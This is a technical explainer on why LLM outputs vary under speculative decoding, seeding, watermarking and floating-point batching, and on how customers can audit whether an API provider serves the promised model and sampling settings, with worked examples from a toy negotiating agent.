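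Speculative decoding is also harder to implement when serving many users at once, because the engine keeps a different number of drafted tokens for each. Zhang and colleagues found that two published implementations tracked positions incorrectly and produced repeated words or meaningless symbols, even though their reported speeds were competitive. Zhang and colleagues' corrected versions matched ordinary greedy decoding on 90.8% to 97.3% of outputs, and they attribute the remaining mismatches to rounding. Rounding can change a greedy output even when the algorithm is exact. In *Evaluating Losslessness in Speculative Decoding Under Finite-Precision Inference*, Koziev, Sinev and Oseledets (2026) got identical texts for only 45% of prompts. When sampling is random, the same seed can also give a different token under speculation, because the algorithm uses random numbers differently.

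Whether a provider's speculative decoding changes the policy therefore depends on the acceptance rule and on whether the engine gives that rule the right probabilities. If the provider switches to a draft model that gives accept, counter and refuse probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the software still keeps 70% of drafts under the exact rule, and the agent still accepts 60% of offers. With a lenience factor of 0.5, the software keeps every draft and the switch raises the agent's acceptance rate from 50% to 90%, so under a relaxed rule the draft model is part of the served policy.

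## Same distribution, same sample, same arithmetic

Exact speculative decoding leaves the probability of every output unchanged, yet a developer who repeats a request with the same seed may get a different answer after the provider turns speculation on. Two systems can be "the same" in three senses:

- They have the same distribution if they give every output the same probability. Replacing one with the other is then distribution-preserving.
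- They give the same sample if they return the same output for every seed. Replacing one with the other is then sample-preserving.
- They do the same arithmetic if every number they compute, from the first layer to the final draw, agrees to the last bit.

Two decoding setups that perform the same arithmetic produce the same sample, because the output depends only on the numbers computed. If they produce the same sample for each seed, they also have the same output distribution, provided the seeds come from the same source.

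Two systems can give the same sample with different arithmetic. Suppose rounding makes one engine compute the logit of "accept" as 1.79 and another as 1.80. If "accept" has the highest logit in both engines, both choose it at temperature 0, whatever the seed. Systems with the same distribution can also give different samples from the same random number, because there is more than one way to turn that number into a token.

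### Two ways to draw a token

A seed determines a series of pseudorandom numbers between 0 and 1. Inverse-transform sampling gives each token a segment of the line from 0 to 1, as in the best-of-n derivation, and picks the token whose segment contains the next number. In the order accept, counter, refuse, the negotiating agent's segments end at 0.6, 0.9 and 1, so a draw of 0.65 picks counter. In the reverse order, the segments end at 0.1, 0.4 and 1, so the same draw picks accept.

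The segments have the same lengths in both orders, so the probabilities are still 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. But the two orders give the same token only when the random number falls between 0.4 and 0.6, which happens 20% of the time. Two independent draws from this distribution would give the same token 46% of the time.

Gumbel-max sampling uses a separate random number u(v) for every token v. It turns each one into a noise value g(v) = −ln(−ln u(v)) and picks the token with the highest

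z(v) + T · g(v)

where z(v) is the logit and T the temperature. If the seed's first three numbers are 0.65, 0.80 and 0.30, the noise values are 0.84, 1.50 and −0.19. At temperature 1 the totals for accept, counter and refuse are 2.63, 2.60 and −0.19, so the agent accepts.

At temperature 1, this method selects each token v with probability p(v). The token with the highest total is the one with the lowest value of −ln u(v) / p(v). For each token, this value has the same distribution as the waiting time for an event that happens at random at rate p(v). The probability that a given event happens first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. Here the rates sum to 1, so that probability is p(v). The same argument works at other temperatures with the rescaled probabilities.

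According to Karvonen and colleagues, most modern engines, including vLLM, use Gumbel-max sampling because it is faster on GPUs, while some software built on Hugging Face's library uses the inverse transform. A developer who moves a model between them with the same settings and seed should therefore expect different text, though drawn from the same distribution.

### Speculative decoding with a fixed seed

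With ordinary speculative decoding, the token that a seed produces also depends on the draft model. Suppose the seed again gives 0.65, 0.80 and 0.30, and the software uses the first number to draft a token, the second to test it and the third to choose a replacement if the test fails. The cautious draft model gives accept, counter and refuse probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, so 0.65 drafts "refuse". The software rejects that draft because 0.80 exceeds the limit of 0.25, and it substitutes "accept". A second draft model, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, drafts "accept". The software rejects that too, because 0.80 exceeds 0.6/0.9, and the third number selects "counter".

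| Method, with the same three random numbers | Token |
|---|---|
| Inverse transform, order accept, counter, refuse | counter |
| Inverse transform, reverse order | accept |
| Gumbel-max | accept |
| Speculative decoding, cautious draft model | accept |
| Speculative decoding, second draft model | counter |

Every method in the table accepts 60% of offers over many seeds.

Later tokens can change even if the first one doesn't. If an engine reads its random numbers from a single stream, it uses one per token for the inverse transform but several per token during speculation, so the next token starts from a different place in the stream. Engines can avoid this by computing each random number from the seed and the token's position. *Speculative Decoding Is Less Speculative Than You Think* (Zeng and Zanette, 2026) does this with a hash function.

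Fixing the positions doesn't remove the draft model's influence. Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2024) remove it in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* by giving both models the same Gumbel noise. Each model picks the token with the highest sum of log probability and noise, using its own probabilities. The software keeps the draft token if the picks match and otherwise outputs the target model's pick. The output is the target model's pick in both cases, so it is exactly what ordinary Gumbel-max sampling from the target model would give for that seed.

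The cost is a lower rate of kept drafts. They show that the two picks agree with probability

Σ 1 / Σ max(p(u)/p(v), q(u)/q(v))

where the outer sum runs over tokens v that both models can produce, and the inner sum over all tokens u. For the target model and the cautious draft model this is 0.63, compared with 0.70 under the usual rule. With four drafted tokens per round and a draft step that takes 5% of the time of a target step, decoding is 2.0 times as fast instead of 2.3. In tests with a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the text stayed the same whether the draft model had nine billion or two billion parameters.

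Zeng and Zanette use the fixed random numbers to choose which tokens to draft. The software can compute the noise before the target model runs, so it can first draft the tokens that the noise makes more likely to be selected. One version drafts a tree of possible continuations. Its output is identical to that of ordinary sampling with the same noise, and its throughput was up to 24.6% higher than that of strong baselines. The second version prepares drafts for the next round in advance and uses the usual acceptance test. It preserves the distribution, but the output for a given seed can still depend on the draft model.

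*List-Level Distribution Coupling with Applications to Speculative Decoding and Lossy Compression* (2025) offers a guarantee between these two for when the draft model proposes several sequences at once. The output can depend on the drafted sequences, but the same sequences must always lead to the same output distribution. Removing the dependence altogether would require the software to keep matching the target model's choices to drafts it has already rejected, which wastes effort.

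### Watermarks that preserve the distribution

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets a provider recognise its own model's text. One common design replaces the sampler's random numbers with numbers computed from a secret key and the previous few tokens. Gumbel-max sampling tends to choose tokens with high numbers. For the negotiating agent, the chosen tokens' numbers average about 0.70, compared with 0.5 in unrelated text. Someone with the key can recompute the numbers and check for the higher average.

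If the key is random, the agent's probabilities are still 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. But a provider keeps its key for a long time, and with a fixed key, an identical prompt always yields the same first token. If the key makes an inverse-transform sampler draw the number 0.65 for a certain offer, the agent makes a counteroffer every time it sees that offer in the same context. A counterpart who ran the decision 860 times to estimate the refusal rate would get 860 counteroffers. The total variation distance between this behaviour and the base distribution is 0.7.

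*Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes watermarks that preserve the distribution of one token, of one complete response, and of many responses together. Existing methods preserve the first two because they never reuse a combination of key and context within a response, but they don't preserve the third. Ten independent answers to the same offer would all give the same action only about 0.6% of the time, but with a fixed key they always do. Wu and colleagues prove that no watermark can avoid this when keys repeat, because reducing the bias also weakens the signal, and removing the bias completely makes the watermark undetectable.

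Using a new key for every response would prevent repeats, but the detector would have to try every key the provider had ever used. If each key has a 0.1% chance of falsely flagging a text, and the errors are independent, a search through 1,000 keys would flag 63% of human-written texts.

Other designs keep some randomness. Wu and colleagues describe one that arranges the tokens in an order set by the key, removes the first half of the probability and doubles the rest. If the order is accept, counter, refuse, the agent's probabilities for those three actions become 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. If the order is reversed, they become 1, 0 and 0. The two sets average to the original 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but a counterpart who always meets the same key sees only one set.

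Reusing random numbers can also be deliberate. In *Waste Not, Want Not*, De Mijolla, Saddiq and Moore (2025) reuse Gumbel noise to make a model answer reworded versions of a question more consistently. Suppose rewording an offer changes the probabilities of an agent's three actions from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05. Independent draws would give the same action for both wordings 50% of the time. Shared noise raises this to 89% without changing either distribution. Lowering the temperature also makes answers more consistent, but it changes the distribution, and De Mijolla and colleagues had to roughly halve the temperature to match the effect of shared noise.

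### Why temperature 0 is not repeatable

Computers store most of the numbers in a language model with a limited number of significant digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10^20 from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. The order can affect logits because each logit, like most of the numbers used to compute it, is a sum of thousands of products.

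Thinking Machines Lab argues that the usual operations in language models add their terms in a fixed order for a given input. It therefore rejects the popular explanation that outputs vary because a GPU's many cores finish in an unpredictable order. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave the same bits each time.

The order of addition changes with the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. A kernel (a small GPU program) may split one long sum among several cores to keep them busy when the batch is small, but give each core whole sums when it is large. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service, so a customer's logits vary slightly with traffic. Spreading a model over a different number of GPUs also changes the order. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference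 Mismatch* reports that kernels that give the same result at every batch size do not solve that problem. Karvonen and colleagues note that in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some parts of the network, other requests in the batch can affect which parts a token uses.

At temperature 0 such differences matter only when the top two tokens are nearly tied, but a long text has many chances for a near-tie. Thinking Machines Lab gave a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with 1,000 tokens per answer. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

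In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) saw the same pattern with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. They ran 350 requests one at a time and then again in batches of varying size. The two versions of an answer usually matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch, most pairs had almost no matching tokens at the same positions. The mismatched token becomes part of the context, so the model continues a different text from there.

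### The cost of identical outputs

Batch-invariant computation makes each kernel add its terms in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab used it to get 1,000 identical answers about Feynman. The method is slower because the fixed order prevents the kernel from dividing the work in the fastest way. Generating 1,000 short texts with an eight-billion-parameter model took 26 seconds with vLLM's default settings, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after an improvement to one kernel.

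LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, another inference engine, adopted the approach. Gond and colleagues found that throughput fell by 24% to 36% when SGLang ran large jobs in deterministic mode. A single request can also slow down the others. The server produced 931 tokens per second with 11 requests running normally, but only 415 when one of them needed a repeatable answer, because all 11 then had to use the slower kernels.

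LLM-42 adapts speculative decoding to avoid this. The model first generates tokens with the ordinary fast kernels, then checks them in blocks. Each check is a pass of fixed size, so the order of addition is always the same. The software keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, takes the next token from the check and discards the rest. It also replaces the stored intermediate results from the fast pass with those from the check, since rounding differences in them could affect later tokens. In the test with 11 requests, the server produced 911 tokens per second.

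When Gond and colleagues checked 32 tokens at a time, the model had to rewrite about 7% of its tokens, compared with 46% when they checked 256 at a time. Checking small blocks from several requests together kept the overhead of both checking and rewriting low. Even when every request needed a repeatable answer, LLM-42 was faster than SGLang's own mode in seven of eight large-job tests. However, the prototype briefly pauses all other requests during each check, and it does not yet support speculative decoding or reusing stored results between requests.

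LLM-42 also shows that a practical system can give the same sample without always doing the same arithmetic. The fast pass may compute different bits each time, but the user receives only tokens that have passed the check.

### When rounding changes the policy

If a policy is a map from contexts to probabilities, bit-level differences in the computation matter only as far as they change those probabilities. A different output for the same seed is poor evidence that the probabilities have changed much. Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens, each a choice between two options with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and rounding shifts them to 0.601 and 0.399. With inverse-transform sampling, each draw has a 0.1% chance of landing between 0.6 and 0.601, so the same seed gives a different text 63% of the time. But the KL divergence between the two distributions of complete texts is only about 0.002, so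 by Pinsker's inequality the probability of any event differs by at most about 3 percentage points.

Greedy decoding is much more sensitive to small numerical differences than sampling at temperature 1. Suppose the logit for "accept" is 0.001 above the logit for "counter" in one batch and 0.001 below it in another, and no other token is likely. The probability of accepting falls by 0.0005 at temperature 1, but from 1 to 0 at temperature 0. Developers often choose temperature 0 to make an agent predictable, but when two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny numerical difference can reverse the agent's decision.

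The actual policy at temperature 0 is therefore an average over the batches a request might land in. For the Feynman prompt, that policy produced "New York City" about 0.8% of the time, while a strictly greedy policy would produce the same continuation every time. Traffic varies over the day, so the average might vary too.

Whether a difference of this size matters depends on the use. In reinforcement learning, rounding alone can create a mismatch between the engine and the learner. When Thinking Machines Lab trained an eight-billion-parameter model without correcting for this mismatch, the reward collapsed partway through, at about the time the KL divergence between the engine and the learner spiked. When the lab corrected for it with importance ratios, the divergence mostly stayed around 0.001 and training went smoothly, as it also did when the engine and the learner agreed to the last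 bit. This was a single comparison, but it suggests that a process that takes its own outputs as input can amplify differences a user would never notice.

Karvonen and colleagues let the user decide how much deviation to accept as noise. In their tests of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, an implementation built on Hugging Face's library differed from their vLLM reference about as much as a version that stored some intermediate results in a coarser number format. They judged this difference too large to count as harmless, even though the Hugging Face version was meant to do the same calculation. A claim such as "identical apart from rounding" therefore needs a tolerance, preferably a limit on how much the output probabilities can change.

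### The fault that dropped the most probable token

In August and September 2025, a numerical problem at Anthropic caused errors far larger than rounding noise. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three separate faults that made Claude models worse, one of them in the sampler. Some of Anthropic's servers use TPUs, Google's machine learning chips. To save time, the sampler on those servers used an approximate top-k operation, which was supposed to find the most probable tokens and make mistakes only among the least probable ones.

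The models computed probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler, which translates the software into instructions for the chip, converted some operations to 32 bits. Different operations could therefore rank different tokens as most probable, and the most probable token was sometimes left out of the selection. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed tokens going missing at temperature 0 and added a workaround. On August 26, 2025, engineers removed the workaround during a rewrite because they believed they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a deeper fault in the approximate top-k operation, which sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

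If the sampler drops "accept" from the negotiating agent's options, the probabilities become 0, 0.75 and 0.25. The total variation distance from the intended distribution is 0.6, the probability of the missing token. Dropping the top token therefore distorts the distribution most when that token's probability is highest. Anthropic typically used a top-p of 0.99 or 0.999, which removes at most 1% of the probability at each token. Dropping a top token with probability 0.99 removes 99%. No caller had changed the temperature, top-p or any other setting.

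Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and thought it probably affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. According to its status notice, quoted by Willison (2025) in *Anthropic status*, the problem occurred in Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 between August 26 and September 5. Anthropic undid the change for Haiku on September 4 and for Opus 3 on September 12. It also undid the change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it could not reproduce the fault there. Some English answers contained Thai and Chinese characters. Karvonen and colleagues attribute these to the missing top tokens, but Anthropic traces them to a different fault, which gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been rare.

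The sampler fault was hard to find because the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Testing the operation directly might have worked better. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a software developer who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests. Theorem Labs describes a way to generate tests from the operation's specification alone, which it says would have caught the fault.

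Anthropic replaced the approximate operation with an exact one and moved more of the calculation to 32 bits, which slightly reduced efficiency. The fix could slightly change which tokens near the top-p cutoff are kept, and Anthropic suggested that some users might want to adjust their top-p values.

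## What outputs and seeds can prove

Someone who doubts that an agent follows its stated policy usually has only the agent's outputs as evidence. A provider could make that evidence much stronger by also releasing the random seed behind each output, but some changes to the sampler would still be hard to detect.

### A single output

Suppose a provider has committed to running the negotiating agent at temperature 1 with no truncation. Every token then has a nonzero probability, so no single output can prove that the provider broke the commitment. Almost any 500-token text is extremely improbable even under the policy that produced it, so a low probability alone isn't suspicious. An output is evidence of a breach only to the extent that some other policy would have made it more likely.

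If the provider has instead committed to a top-p of 0.8, one refusal is enough to show that it broke the commitment, because a refusal is impossible under that policy. The exception is a token near the cutoff, which rounding can put inside the provider's kept set but outside the verifier's. Karvonen and colleagues found that between 0.01% and 0.12% of tokens fell outside the verifier's kept set in honest runs on vLLM with a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 50. At a rate of 0.1%, an honest answer of 1,000 tokens contains one such token on average. A verifier therefore has to consider how far outside the set a token lies, or how often tokens fall outside it over a large sample.

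This check can detect looser sampling settings but not tighter ones. When Karvonen and colleagues lowered top-p to 0.85, the share of tokens outside the set was 0.00%, because the looser cutoff also allows every token that the tighter one allows. When they raised the temperature to 1.1, the share rose to between 0.40% and 0.85%, probably because vLLM applies temperature before top-p, and a flatter distribution needs more tokens to reach 95%.

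### Counting decisions

A change of temperature removes no actions, so an observer has to count them. Suppose the provider claims temperature 1 but runs the agent at 0.5. The average evidence per decision is

KL = 0.783 ln(0.783/0.6) + 0.196 ln(0.196/0.3) + 0.022 ln(0.022/0.1) ≈ 0.208 − 0.084 − 0.033 = 0.091

The observer therefore needs about 50 independent decisions for 100-to-1 evidence. Smaller changes take far more:

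| Actual temperature | accept | counter | refuse | KL divergence | Decisions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.783 | 0.196 | 0.022 | 0.091 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 0.625 | 0.289 | 0.085 | 0.0018 | 2,500 |
| 1.1 | 0.578 | 0.308 | 0.113 | 0.0014 | 3,400 |
| 2 | 0.473 | 0.334 | 0.193 | 0.050 | 90 |

The number rises so steeply because, for temperatures near 1,

KL ≈ ½ (1/T − 1)² Var(ln p)

where Var(ln p) is the variance of the chosen action's log-probability, 0.315 for this agent. Halving the shift in 1/T therefore quadruples the number of decisions needed. If all the actions are equally likely, the variance is zero and no number of decisions can reveal the temperature.

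A provider can also hide a large change by applying it to only some decisions. If the agent runs at temperature 0.5 for a random tenth of its decisions, the observer needs about 6,000 decisions to detect the change instead of 50. All these figures assume that the observer knows the base distribution and which alternative to test for, but in practice observers rarely know either.

### Tests that need only text

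Black-box tests compare the service's outputs with those of a trusted copy of the model, so they don't need a specific alternative. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a two-sample problem, which means testing whether two collections of text come from the same distribution. It measures the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token. It then adds together the average similarities within the two collections and subtracts twice the average similarity between them.

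For the negotiating agent's one-token answers, two draws at temperature 1 match 46% of the time, two at temperature 0.5 match 65%, and one from each match 53%. The statistic is 0.46 + 0.65 − 2 × 0.53 = 0.05, and it would be zero if the two distributions were the same. To see whether an observed value could be due to chance, the tester repeatedly draws both collections from the trusted copy and counts how often the statistic is at least as large.

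With 25 prompts and ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a change) of 77.4% for watermarks and quantisation, which stores a model's weights in a coarser number format. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints that served Llama models in the summer of 2024 and flagged 11, for less than a dollar per audit.

The test compares one position at a time, so it can miss differences between agents entirely. Suppose two agents both accept each of two offers half of the time, but one always gives the same answer to both offers and the other always gives opposite answers. The probabilities at each position are identical, so the statistic averages zero however many answers the tester collects.

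*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the service. The tester draws 100 answers to the same prompt from a local copy of the model and scores every answer, including the service's, by how far down the model's ranking its tokens tend to be. The service's answer then gets a percentile among the 100, with ties broken at random. If the service runs the same policy as the copy, the percentiles across prompts are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the negotiating agent, 60% of percentiles should be below 0.6, because the top-ranked action has probability 0.6. If the service used temperature 0.5 instead, 78% would be.

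Because the test uses one answer per prompt, the tester can send ordinary user prompts, which a dishonest provider would find hard to recognise and redirect to the genuine model. Zhu and colleagues also simulated providers that substitute another model for only a share of requests, and averaged the detection rate across shares from zero to 100%. The average was between 39% and 64% when the substitute had 4-bit weights, and between 5% and 13% when it had 8-bit weights, compared with a false alarm rate of 5%.

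Bruckner (2026) uses even less text in *One Token Is Enough*. He asked 165 models for one-word answers to requests such as a random number between 1 and 100, in four languages. The answers given most often differ from model to model, and in the median case the most common answer took 71% of the draws. To check an endpoint, the tester measures how far its answer frequencies are from those of a trusted deployment and accepts the claim if the distance is below a threshold. With the threshold set so that false acceptances and false rejections are equally common, the error rate was 7.3% using all 40 combinations of task and language, and 10.6% using about 120 requests. The whole survey cost $34.44.

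### A different model or different settings?

All three tests compare served policies, so they can flag an endpoint that runs exactly the promised weights.

| Test | Held fixed | Could be mistaken for a new model |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sample | temperature 1, no truncation, length limit, chat template | another temperature, template or system prompt |
| Rank-based | temperature 0.5, top-p 1, length limit | another temperature, top-p or system prompt |
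| Single-token | temperature 1, system prompt, reasoning off | another temperature or system prompt, hidden reasoning |

A change in temperature alone can trigger the two-sample test. When Gao and colleagues kept the weights the same and changed the temperature from 1 to 0.5 or 1.5, the test detected the change in at least 97% of trials. Their results for Perplexity are therefore ambiguous. Its Llama endpoints failed every audit, and its version of one model was about as far from the reference as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Its answers also looked less varied than they should have. Altered weights could explain that, but so could a server that didn't apply the requested temperature of 1.

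Formatting can cause a false alarm too. Zhu and colleagues found that the two-sample test flagged one Mistral endpoint in every trial because the service dropped the space at the start of each answer. After they restored the space, the test flagged the endpoint in 21% of trials. They also found their own test more sensitive than the two-sample test to changes in temperature and top-p. They consider this an advantage, since a customer would want to know about a wrong setting as well as a wrong model.

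Hidden system prompts cause the most trouble for tests on text. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ran five models with the correct weights but an added system prompt. The two-sample test wrongly reported a different model in 67% of cases, and the rank-based test did so in 53%. The paper's alternative uses tool calls instead of text. It records which tool an agent calls when several would do the job equally well, such as three calendar programs, and compares the frequencies over 20 such choices with 50 samples each. This test had a false alarm rate of 7% under added prompts and distinguished all 630 pairs of different models.

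Whether those alarms were false depends on what was promised. A hidden system prompt changes the served policy but not the weights, so someone who was promised policy P has good reason to object, while someone who was promised only a particular model does not. Tool choice is better evidence of whether that model was served.

Testing outputs can't completely settle a claim about weights. Halving the temperature gives the same probabilities as doubling the output layer's weights, so the test can't distinguish the two changes. A provider might also disguise one model as another. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026), on identifying the models behind coding agents, cites work in which a provider tunes a weaker model to imitate another's fingerprint.

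The tester also can't set the temperature on some models. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) had to leave it at the provider's default for Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5. Bruckner excluded models whose reasoning he could not turn off. The tester can still compare a reseller with the official service if both use the default, but won't know what the default is.

### Replaying the seed

A seed turns a claim about probabilities into a claim about individual tokens. Karvonen and colleagues use this in a method called Token-DiFR. The provider records the seed along with the output. The verifier runs the claimed model over the finished text, which takes a single pass because every token is already known, and regenerates the Gumbel noise g from the seed. At each position, the verifier finds the token v̂ that should have won and compares it with the token v* that the provider reported:

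score = [z(v̂) + T · g(v̂)] − [z(v*) + T · g(v*)]

The score is zero if the two tokens are the same. The method caps scores so that a few extreme values can't dominate the average, and it assigns the maximum score to any token outside the kept set.

With the seed used earlier, the totals for accept, counter and refuse were 2.63, 2.60 and −0.19. If the provider reports "accept", the score is zero. A report of "counter" scores about 0.035, which a small rounding difference could explain, while "refuse" scores 2.82, which rounding can't explain. Without the seed, a refusal wouldn't stand out, because the agent refuses 10% of offers.

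Knowing the seeds helps most when the change in temperature is small. Suppose first that both machines do exactly the same arithmetic, so that one mismatch refutes the claim. With shared noise, temperatures 1 and 0.5 lead to different actions in 19% of decisions, so the first mismatch comes after about five decisions on average. Temperatures 1 and 1.1 lead to different actions in 2.5% of decisions, so the first mismatch comes after about 41. Without seeds, the observer needed 50 decisions in the first case and 3,400 in the second. The difference arises because, for small temperature shifts, the mismatch rate grows in proportion to the shift, whereas KL divergence grows with its square.

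Machines round differently, so the verifier has to average the scores over many tokens and compare the result with scores from honest runs. Karvonen and colleagues tested three open-weight models on 2,000 prompts. The specified settings were temperature 1, top-p 0.95, top-k 50 and a fixed seed. The honest runs used two types of GPU, with the model on one GPU or split across four. Each faulty run changed one thing.

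The table gives results for the hardest of the three models, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each figure is the probability that a batch of tokens from the faulty run has a higher average score than a batch from an honest run, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The cache holds intermediate results that the model reuses for later tokens.

| Tokens in batch | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 |
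|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.871 | 0.707 | 0.593 | 0.505 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

The test identified 4-bit weights almost perfectly within 300 tokens, but it could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 even with 10,000. With false alarms limited to 1%, it was no better than chance at detecting the temperature change.

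The share of matching tokens can make a dishonest provider look more honest than an honest one. A provider with the wrong temperature but the same type of GPU as the verifier matched about 99% of tokens, while an honest provider with a different type of GPU matched 97% for this model. Most honest runs matched over 98%. When Karvonen and colleagues compared only runs on matching hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the temperature change. For the two smaller models, a few thousand were enough even on mixed hardware.

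A high match rate also doesn't prove by itself that the seed is right. Even with the wrong seed, 76% to 85% of tokens matched, because most tokens in ordinary text are nearly certain regardless of the noise. Only the uncertain tokens provide evidence about the seed, so checking it takes many more tokens of text than decisions by the negotiating agent.

At temperature 0 no token is drawn at random, so the verifier needs no seed and only checks that each token ranked first. Karvonen and colleagues checked five public providers of Llama 3.1 8B this way in November 2025. Groq's outputs were close to the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's fit the 8-bit weights it advertised. The other three diverged more, but at least two of them used an older chat template and system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. A provider could also evade this check by running the right model only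 for requests at temperature 0.

At other temperatures, the provider has to record its seeds and disclose how its sampler uses them. The verifier also needs the weights, so an outsider can't replay a closed model. Karvonen and colleagues point out that if these conditions are met, a verifier can check any logged request long after it was made. A match still doesn't show whether the provider drew other outputs and discarded them.

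Karvonen and colleagues tested only ordinary sampling from one model, not speculative or constrained decoding. They sketch an extension to speculative decoding in which the provider also records whether each token was a kept draft, a replacement or the extra token at the end of a round, and the verifier runs both the draft and target models. For an agent, one can also compare actions instead of tokens. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), which is about tracing the causes of agents' failures, reports how often a hosted model picks the same action on replay, instead of assuming that it always does. A local model replayed exactly when it handled one request at a time with a fixed seed.

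### Why average likelihood is weaker evidence

A verifier with the weights but no seeds can compute the cross-entropy, which is the average of −ln p over the provider's tokens, and compare it with the value for honest outputs. But many different policies have the same cross-entropy. For the negotiating agent at temperature 1, it is 0.90. An agent that accepts 78% of offers, refuses 22% and never makes a counteroffer has the same value, although its total variation distance from P is 0.3.

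A provider can exploit this by lowering the temperature to hide a switch to 4-bit weights. In an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model, the switch raised the average from 0.38 to 0.40, and lowering the temperature to 0.89 brought it down to 0.37. Checking the tokens against the seed still revealed the change, because only 92% matched, compared with 99% in honest runs. On Llama 3.1 8B, the same trick reduced detection by cross-entropy almost to chance, but Token-DiFR still worked.

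The average also depends on the task. A correct list of consecutive numbers has a much lower cross-entropy than a correct list of random numbers, so a verifier has to compare outputs from the same kind of task.

Cross-entropy is still worth computing. It detected the temperature of 1.1 that Token-DiFR missed on mixed hardware, because a higher temperature raises the average (from 0.27 to 0.29 for the larger Qwen model), whereas rounding errors mostly cancel out. To evade both checks, a provider would have to keep the average cross-entropy at its expected level and also choose nearly all the tokens that the seed determines.

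### Activation fingerprints

The forward pass, which turns the context into logits, accounts for most of the compute used to run a model. A verifier can check it more directly through the model's activations, the numbers it computes along the way. In Activation-DiFR, the second method of Karvonen and colleagues, the provider and verifier each multiply their activation vector at a token by the same random matrix, which shrinks thousands of numbers to a handful while roughly preserving distances. The provider sends its short vector to the verifier, which measures the distance between the two.

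Activations provide evidence even when the chosen tokens match, so the method needs very little text. It detected 4-bit weights in the larger Qwen model almost perfectly from two tokens, while Token-DiFR needed 300. It needed about 16 tokens to detect an 8-bit cache. On matching hardware, detecting the 8-bit cache with high accuracy required fingerprints of less than half a byte per token. On mixed hardware, meeting the strictest accuracy target took 30 bytes per token.

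The fingerprint doesn't verify how the tokens were sampled. A provider could write any text, run the promised model over it and send genuine activations. If the negotiating agent's provider replaced every refusal with an acceptance, the fingerprints would still match. In the experiments, with false alarms limited to 1%, activation fingerprints were no better than chance at detecting a wrong seed or a temperature of 1.1. The fingerprints still remove the main financial reason to cheat, because a provider that secretly serves a cheaper model would also have to run the promised one to produce them. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both methods where the stakes are high.

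### The Kimi Vendor Verifier

Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models, and many other companies serve them. After it released K2 Thinking, users reported strange benchmark scores. Moonshot's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces a significant portion of these cases to misused decoding settings rather than a defect in the model. Moonshot first made its own interface enforce a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 when the model is reasoning. It then found widespread differences between its official service and those of other providers, and released the Kimi Vendor Verifier so that anyone could test a provider's service.

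The verifier checks the settings first. In the version documented in EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)*, the program sends tiny requests, such as one asking the model to say "OK", and sets one parameter at a time. It tests temperature, top-p, the presence and frequency penalties, and the number of answers per request. For each parameter, the service should accept the official value and return an error for a different one. The program sends 55 requests in total, covering several ways of deploying the model.

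The check shows how a service handles requests, but not necessarily how it samples. A server could reject a temperature of 0.5, accept 1.0 and then draw tokens at 0.8. Detecting this mismatch requires one of the statistical tests or a replay.

A vendor that passes goes on to five benchmarks, each meant to expose a different kind of fault:

- OCRBench, on reading text in images, is a five-minute test of whether image input works at all.
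- MMMU Pro checks how the service prepares more varied images.
- AIME 2025 requires long answers, which can reveal coarser number formats and cache errors that short answers hide.
- A tool-call test measures whether the model calls tools when it should and whether the calls follow the required schema.
- SWE-Bench tests complete coding tasks, but Kimi has not released this part.

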